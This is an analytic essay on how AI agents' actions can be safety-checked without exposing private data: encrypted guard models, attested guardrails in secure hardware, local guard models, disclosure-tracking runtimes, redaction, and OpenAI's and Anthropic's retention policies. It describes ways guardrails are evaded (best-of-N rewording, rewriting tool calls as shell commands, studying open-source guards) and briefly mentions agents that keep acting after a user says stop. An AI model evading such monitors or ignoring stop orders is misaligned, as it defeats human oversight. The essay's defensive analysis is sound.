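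Encrypted scoring would make more sense for a classifier that is too large to run on the user's machine, or one whose owner can keep it secret even from people who see its answers. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran complete guard models (language models trained to classify material as safe or unsafe) under homomorphic encryption.

The setting is a chatbot that answers encrypted prompts, whose operator wants to refuse harmful requests without reading them. The guard computes an encrypted number g, which is 1 for a safe prompt and 0 for a harmful one. The server then calculates g × answer + (1 − g) × refusal. The user decrypts either the chatbot's answer or the refusal, and the operator never learns which. Because g is only approximately 0 or 1, a refusal can contain traces of the blocked answer, so the server adds noise to hide them.

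The encrypted guards made the same decisions as the ordinary versions 99.7% of the time. But running Llama Guard, which has 8 billion parameters, as a separate model took about 140 GiB of extra GPU memory and a second data-center GPU. It added no delay, but only because it ran alongside an even slower encrypted chatbot. An agent's check usually has no such slow process to run alongside. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *LLM-Redactor* that fully encrypted language models are 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary ones.

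*HE-Guardrail* also covers harmful prompts, not tool calls. Encrypting an agent guard of similar size may well be possible, but nobody seems to have published a test of one.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including software the computer's operator controls. A checker could run an ordinary classifier inside a TEE, which would let the classifier process the action in plain text without the checker's staff being able to read it.

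Users need to confirm that the right program is running. In remote attestation, the hardware computes and signs a hash of the program it has loaded. The user's software compares that hash with the hash of the published code and sends the action only if they match. This can provide confidentiality and integrity without the slowdown of homomorphic encryption, as long as the published code doesn't save or pass on what it reads.

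The user has to trust the hardware instead of the checker. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that TEEs guard against software attacks but aren't designed to be secure against someone with physical access. According to Agyemang and colleagues, TEEs also don't protect against a compromised manufacturer. Forough and colleagues add that protecting the model doesn't automatically protect the databases and tools it uses.

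Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used a TEE only for integrity. They considered a user who can't tell whether the developer of an online agent runs the safety check it advertises. The developer puts the agent and an open-source guardrail inside a TEE. For each response, the hardware signs a statement covering the guardrail's code, the user's input and the response, and the user can verify that statement. In simulated attacks, verification caught all 10 changes to the guardrail and all 200 changes to the signed statement or the response.

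Proof-of-Guardrail doesn't hide the user's input from the developer, who typically passes messages between the user and the agent. In the tests, the program inside the TEE also sent its model calls, including those to the guard model, to outside services. The proof showed that the program had called the guard model, but the text being checked still went to another company.

The TEE made responses and safety checks 25% to 38% slower, and each signed statement took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but that was only 19 cents an hour instead of one. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the result as proof of safety. The guardrail they used caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test, and a dishonest developer can study an open-source guardrail to find ways around it.

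### Guard models on the user's machine

A guard model that runs locally exposes no additional data. Low accuracy used to be its drawback, but small models have become much better at judging tool calls.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard to judge each call before it runs. Their training data included sequences of actions that were identical up to one point, where one continued with an unsafe action and the others with a safe one. They also added harmless uses of the same tools so that the model couldn't learn to flag a tool by its name. On two collections of tool calls, StepGuard averaged 84.8% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4.

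Luo and colleagues compared StepGuard with SealCall on 416 of their calls. StepGuard had the higher F1, 0.882 to 0.837, even though they ran a compressed version of it without complete descriptions of the tools. Some of the tasks may have been in StepGuard's training data.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, compared hosted models with open ones that a user could run privately. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe actions blocked and the share of safe actions allowed:

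| Guard | Where it can run | AgentDojo | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google's servers | 98.3% | 83.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's servers | 95.4% | 80.7% |
| StepGuard (4 billion parameters) | User's machine | 97.8% | 75.4% |
| TS-Guard (7.6 billion) | User's machine | 90.3% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion) | User's machine, if powerful | 82.4% | 74.2% |

StepGuard nearly matched the best hosted model on AgentDojo but was well behind on AgentHarm, where it blocked 32% of safe actions. AgentDojo is the more relevant test for people protecting their own agents, since they are worried about attackers hijacking the agent, not about their own malicious requests. A company watching for misuse by its employees would care more about AgentHarm.

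Good scores on a benchmark may not carry over to a real agent. Benchmarks usually present tool calls in a standard format, while programming agents often write shell commands. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote the AgentDojo actions as shell commands without changing what they did, the share of safe actions that TS-Guard blocked rose from 7.8% to 29%. Three other specialized guards got worse by 27 to 47 percentage points, while StepGuard and the hosted models barely changed. A 40-line program that converts the commands back to the standard format fixed the problem, but it wouldn't work on arbitrary code.

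Zheng and colleagues also tested StepGuard on working agents. On AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, it reduced successful attacks by 77.3% on average, and the agents' success at ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, the score for harmful behavior fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

Guards built for chatbots work poorly on agents' actions. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes one with only 395 million parameters that averaged an F1 of 82.9 out of 100 on public tests of harmful prompts and responses. But when Zheng and colleagues tested larger guards of this kind on AgentDojo's tool calls, one scored 26.1 and another 0. These guards are designed to detect harmful language, so they can miss a harmful action such as sending the wrong price list in a polite email.

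### Enforcing disclosure rules locally

The quotation example may not need a classifier. GAAP, described in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026), tracks each piece of private data and releases it only to recipients the user has approved.

The agent writes its plan in a simple programming language, and GAAP runs the plan on the user's machine, labeling private data and anything derived from it. Before each tool call, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed that data to go to that recipient. If there is no rule, it asks the user and saves the answer. If the agent tried to email the internal price list to the customer, GAAP would ask the user whether the customer may have the contents of that file.

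GAAP also keeps a record of earlier disclosures. If an agent gives an airline the user's passport number and later downloads a booking confirmation from that airline, GAAP treats the confirmation as something that may contain the number. It would prompt the user before the agent forwarded the confirmation to a friend.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked all of them. A language model acting as a judge let five of the seven succeed on at least some tasks. GAAP's guarantee doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack, so clever wording can't get around its rules.

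On two other benchmarks, this protection made the agent cost 2.9 times as much to run and raised the average time per task from 28 to 188 seconds. The protected agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one on AgentDojo but 10% fewer on the harder benchmark.

GAAP asked users an average of 1.5 questions per task when it saved their answers, compared with 3.8 when it didn't. Its protection depends on the quality of those answers. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, and with GAAP a careless approval can become a permanent rule.

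GAAP also doesn't protect private data that users type into their prompts, and it controls only disclosures, so an agent could still delete a file or book the wrong flight. GAAP suits personal assistants that use well-defined tools better than programming agents, whose improvised scripts are harder to analyze. Local rules and a local guard model could each catch some problems that the other misses.

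### Redacting the query

A user who still wants a remote checker can remove private details before sending the action. Agyemang and colleagues tested software that replaces names, addresses and passwords with placeholders, always using the same placeholder for the same value. A checker could therefore detect that the "bcc" address in Microsoft's sample request differs from the customer's, but might not detect that it belongs to an outsider.

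They ran it on 1,300 invented texts and counted how many of the private items remained at least partly visible:

| Type of text | Private items still at least partly visible |
|---|---|
| Personal details | 15.3% |
| Configuration files with passwords and keys | 31.8% |
| Proprietary code | 58.5% |
| Indirect descriptions of people or organizations | 95.0% |

An example of an indirect description is "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor". The 95% figure somewhat overstates the leakage, because four matching characters counted as a partial leak, and only 11.4% of these descriptions survived word for word. But even without the company's name, the rest of the description could still identify the CFO to someone who knows the industry. Also having a local model rephrase the text lowered the figure only to 94.1%.

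Simple rules also miss details in unexpected formats. *SlotGuard* (2026) calls such rules "structurally brittle" and cites one that finds US Social Security numbers by their hyphens.

No published test seems to measure how redaction affects a remote checker's accuracy on agents' actions. Agyemang and colleagues measured leaks but not the quality of the answers that came back. In the model card for its Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal data in text, OpenAI (2026) warns that too much redaction can remove context needed for review and auditing.

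The closest result comes from a different task. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method for identifying which of several agents wrote each part of a text. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders hardly affected it. That is mildly encouraging, but a customer's name is little help in identifying which agent wrote a sentence, while the safety of an email may depend entirely on who receives it.

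Redaction also requires some of the same judgment as the safety check. *RedactionBench* (2026) points out that the same information can be harmless in one context and private in another. In the quotation example, the software would have to hide the internal prices while leaving enough information for the checker to recognize them as internal. Replacing them with the label "internal price" might be enough, but the user's own software would then have already found the problem.

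## Whether effective monitoring requires disclosure

Relays, encryption and redaction all keep something from the checker, and a security company could reasonably object that it needs that information to do its job. The objection amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Judging an action well requires its context.
2. The context is private.
3. The best judge is an outside company with up-to-date knowledge of attacks on many customers.
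4. Therefore, good monitoring requires disclosing private context to that company.

Luo and colleagues designed SealCall to show that a checker can score an action without reading it. They agree that judging an action often requires private context and that specialists can help, but they reject the conclusion that effective monitoring requires disclosure.

### Private context

The case for sharing context is strongest when the monitor must judge what the user authorized. Luo and colleagues point out that the same email address can mean different things depending on where it first appeared. If the user typed it into the request, the user probably wants the agent to write to it. If it came from a web page the agent read, it may belong to an attacker.

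Many checks need no context from the conversation. A site that distributes malware does so regardless of why the agent opens it. CrowdStrike's checker analyzes only the tool's name and inputs, so at least one large security company thinks it can offer a useful check without the conversation, though this doesn't show that it can catch authorization errors this way. A checker that does need context may not need all of it, since SealCall works from a shortened version.

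The context is often private. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, compares talking to an AI with talking to a doctor or a lawyer, and suggests that an AI account may be "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have." He makes this comparison as the head of OpenAI, which itself monitors users for misuse. An agent's context can be even more sensitive because it includes emails and files from other people, who never agreed to any check.

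A check may disclose all of this context unless the company that already runs the agent does the checking, in which case it discloses little.

### Outside knowledge

Luo and colleagues compare checking agents with the rest of computer security, where customers already hire specialists to detect threats instead of each building its own security department. A small firm has no way of knowing, for example, that a document its agent just opened hijacked forty other companies' agents that morning.

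An outside safety service could send blocklists or guard models to its customers instead of receiving their private context. But the service learns about some attacks by reading customers' queries, so if every customer kept their queries private, its blocklists and models would cover fewer new attacks.

An outside safety service also knows much less about the user than about attackers. For example, it cannot learn from its other customers whether a particular company lets its auditor see internal prices.

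### Disclosure to software and disclosure to people

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that a company has to see the data to judge it. "Disclosure" could mean that a company's software processes a conversation without storing it, that the company stores it for a month, or that an employee reads it. An argument that shows software must process the data can easily seem to justify storage and human review as well.

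In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk at the USENIX Security conference, Tetali challenges the assumption that "safety requires broad visibility into user data." Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, argues that encryption, secure hardware and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without making human access routine. The talk's abstract lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

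*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is more skeptical, arguing that hiding data from a company's employees is different from hiding it from the company's systems, because the company's own software still has to unlock the data and read it. That criticism is fair when customers can't inspect the software, but it is weaker when secure hardware lets them verify which program is running and the program's code is public.

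### Three cases

Monitoring does not always require disclosure. To recognize a known phishing address, a checker needs outside knowledge but not the context in which an agent is opening it. Private information retrieval lets the agent check the address without revealing it, though the check may miss the newest sites.

Suppose the agent is about to email someone the user never authorized. Microsoft uses a similar example to explain why customers might connect an outside checker to Copilot Studio: the checker could block an email that shares too much. Checking such an email requires context, most importantly what the user or employer has allowed. They know that better than any security company, and local rules can enforce their decisions. An outside service could still contribute a list of addresses that attackers use, which the agent's software could search privately.

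The argument is strongest for misuse spread over many accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might show that someone is preparing an attack. DeepLearning.AI's article adds an example from Anthropic's help pages, "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through.

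A check on the user's own machine is little help when the user may be the attacker and no single account holds all the evidence. Sanchit Vir Gogia, a Greyhound Research analyst interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says a system can't detect behavior over time unless it retains some information. Gogia adds that it needn't keep the full text, since security companies have worked with derived indicators for a generation. Gogia considers it harder to verify that such a system works than to build it.

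This case supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument does. The company looking for misuse across accounts is usually the model provider, which already processes the prompts. The monitoring doesn't disclose them to a new party, but it does require the provider or someone else to keep records and link them together.

### What the AI providers argued in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that checking interactions one at a time can miss misuse. Anthropic argues that running automated analysis on each interaction and then discarding the data isn't enough, because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts. It also reports that thieves have used credentials stolen from business customers, and that such cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. OpenAI says harmful intentions often "become clear only when multiple interactions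 are viewed together."

Anthropic and OpenAI initially chose different remedies. In an August 2026 risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called 30-day retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests," and admitted that customers would dislike it. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention and use its Private Safety Processing system to look for patterns. Gogia said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the vendor to keep the alert.

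Anthropic then moved most of the way toward OpenAI's position. In September it announced an alternative that leaves the logs with the customer. Until that system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention. That is hard to reconcile with calling retention "essential", unless Anthropic thinks those customers are unlikely to misuse the models or lose their passwords.

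*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consulting firm Convective, uses OpenAI's developer guide to describe how OpenAI's system works. OpenAI began rolling it out on September 22. When a classifier refers an interaction for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is stored, but no copy of the record. If the customer manages its own encryption key, OpenAI can't decrypt the record with OpenAI's key alone.

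Privacy critics find this insufficient. DeepLearning.AI's article, published before the rollout, argues that attackers can steal any stored data and courts can demand it. In 2025, a court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. Neither company had explained whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company.

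The article also objects that the companies decide what counts as unsafe, and that neither had published an independent audit. Its complaint about missing technical detail is now partly out of date, since OpenAI refers customers to a white paper on the system. For sensitive work, DeepLearning.AI prefers services where the provider can't access the data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 rather than expose its private questions.

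OpenAI began testing something closer to that standard on November 25. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that a small group of business customers can have prompts processed inside isolated hardware that even OpenAI's engineers shouldn't be able to inspect. Customers can verify the hardware's security through attestation. OpenAI offers this alongside Private Safety Processing, so it evidently thinks sealed processing and misuse monitoring can coexist. The product is in alpha, and OpenAI hasn't given a date for wider release.

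Neither company's announcement includes the number of attacks its monitoring has caught. The explanation of why cross-account monitoring should help is convincing, but customers can't tell how much protection keeping the logs gives them.

### Whom the monitoring serves

People may feel differently about the same monitoring depending on whom it protects.

| Who benefits | What the monitoring looks for | Whose consent could justify it |
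|---|---|---|
| The user | An attacker who hijacks the agent or steals the user's password | The user's |
| The employer | An employee or agent that shares company data improperly | The employer's, though employees may have little say |
| The provider | Accounts that break its terms or get around its safeguards | The user's, as a condition of service |
| Third parties | Someone preparing to attack or defraud them | Nobody's, in practice, because the user is the suspect |

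Someone who accepts a phishing check has agreed to let the service check an address, but not necessarily to let it investigate them or report them to their employer.

The same log can serve several purposes. OpenAI wants to detect both attackers who coordinate across accounts and agents that keep acting after a user tells them to stop. Most users would welcome the second kind of monitoring, but the first treats them as possible suspects. A company can promise in its privacy policy to use the data for only one purpose, while a technical limit can make the other use impossible. That protects users' privacy, but it is a serious drawback for anyone a malicious user plans to attack.

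At work, the person who consents to monitoring is often not the person being monitored. Administrators decide whether to connect an outside checker to Copilot Studio, and each query to the checker then includes the employee's identifier. Microsoft's sample request also contains the name and address of a customer, who has no say in the decision. Anthropic notes that large companies have long monitored their own staff for "insider risk" and now want help doing the same for agents.

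Monitoring meant to protect third parties should not depend on the consent of the person being monitored, because a fraudster would refuse. Whether it is justified then depends on how much harm it prevents and how many innocent people are monitored, so the missing figures on both matter more.

### What private checks take away

Investigators need records after an incident. If the checker kept none, the customer may still have them. Copilot Studio, for example, makes detailed audit logs of every interaction with an outside checker. Gogia concludes that zero retention moves the forensic work to the customer instead of removing it, and warns that Private Safety Processing isn't meant to be a forensic record. A bank can handle that work, but a person using an agent at home may have no useful logs. If an attack hits several companies, each will have records of only part of it.

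The checker's ability to learn from attacks on other customers is harder to replace. Customers can choose to send it examples, as OpenAI lets them do to support an investigation, but they would have to notice something wrong first.

Linking abuse across sessions requires identifiers, which relays and anonymous tokens are meant to remove. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems keep enough information to link sessions and are designed to limit who sees the content. The companies don't explain in their announcements whether the software compares one customer's records with another's. If it doesn't, an attacker with stolen accounts at several customer companies might look harmless at each one.

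A provider that receives only an alert can still suspend the account, but it can't read the conversation to check whether the alert was wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer adds value by "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives." Under OpenAI's system, a customer that wants to appeal can share the relevant content with OpenAI. An innocent customer may therefore have to give up some privacy to get a suspension lifted.

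Anthropic's system leaves alerts to the customer's own staff. This makes sense if the culprit is an employee or someone using a stolen password, but less sense if the customer itself is planning an attack. OpenAI at least receives the category of each alert, so it can act without the customer's cooperation.

### Aggregates, escalation and short retention

Providers can learn from users' conversations without having staff browse them. *Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information could be extracted from the system's results, describes the main steps. A language model summarizes what each user asked for, with instructions to leave out personal details. The system groups similar summaries into clusters, describes each cluster, and removes those with too few chats or users, for example fewer than 50 chats.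 Another model then grades each cluster's description for privacy, from 1 (direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (only general details).

*Clio* acknowledges that personal details could still slip through if several of these steps fail on the same material. Even without personal details, a summary might reveal something sensitive about a whole community.

The minimum cluster size protects privacy much as k-anonymity does, but it also hides rare events. If three people use Claude to plan an unusual attack, their chats will probably be too few to form a cluster. A provider can use these aggregates to learn which forms of misuse are common and improve its safeguards. They are much less useful for finding a particular attacker, and it would be unfair to suspend an account for resembling a cluster.

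Escalation, in which software examines everything and people see only the cases it flags, is better suited to finding individuals. OpenAI's terms let it impose "Safety Retention" on particular customers and models if "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity." OpenAI may then store and read the content its classifiers flag, while its retention of everything else stays the same.

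A cross-account attack may consist of requests that look harmless one at a time, so the first filter won't flag them. Random sampling helps only a little. If a system kept one interaction in 100, and an attack consisted of ten innocent-looking requests, the system would keep two or more of them less than half a percent of the time. The filter therefore has to flag a lot of borderline material, and escalation protects privacy less as the filter flags more.

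Short retention limits the damage if the data is later stolen or sold, but a slow attack can last longer than the retention period. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcement explains why 30 days is better than 7 or 90. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Flock Safety, a surveillance company, cut its retention to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of police abuse. It also notes that European companies find it awkward to approve any retention by a provider under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law.

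Most of these alternatives are for businesses. According to Axios, OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, whose existing data settings haven't changed.

### When the service times out

When an outside safety check times out, the disclosure can't be undone, so the remaining choice is whether to let the action proceed unchecked or block it and risk stopping something harmless.

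Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, each fraud costs $20,000, and the checker catches 80% of them. Letting a payment through unchecked costs an average of $1.60 (20,000 × 0.8 ÷ 10,000). If an employee can review a blocked payment in a minute, for perhaps 50 cents, the agent should fail closed, blocking any payment it can't check. If one web page in 10,000 is harmful, each harmful page does $200 of damage, and the checker catches 80% of them, a missed check costs an average of 1.6 cents, and it makes more sense to continue.

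A company that does this calculation may count only its own losses. If its agent emails a customer's records to a stranger, much of the harm falls on the customer. The company will therefore be too willing to fail open unless the law or a contract makes it pay for that harm.

The privacy loss from exposing queries matters when a company decides whether to use the service at all. Every check exposes a query, whether or not the action is harmful, but the company benefits only when the checker answers in time about a harmful action. If one query in 20 timed out and the agent went ahead without an answer, the checker would still receive all 20 queries but could protect the user on at most 19.

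The two harms are also hard to compare in monetary terms. A fraudulent payment is for a specific amount and is usually discovered fairly soon, but an exposed query may do no harm for years and then turn up in a data sale or a court order. Nobody seems to have published an estimate that compares the two for AI agents.

When an outside check fails, a company can sometimes keep monitoring its agent without disclosing much more. Retrying the same query with the same checker discloses little more but takes time. Asking a second company may get a faster answer but discloses the action to another party. A local list or guard model can take over without disclosing anything further, as Chrome's local list does when Google's real-time check fails.
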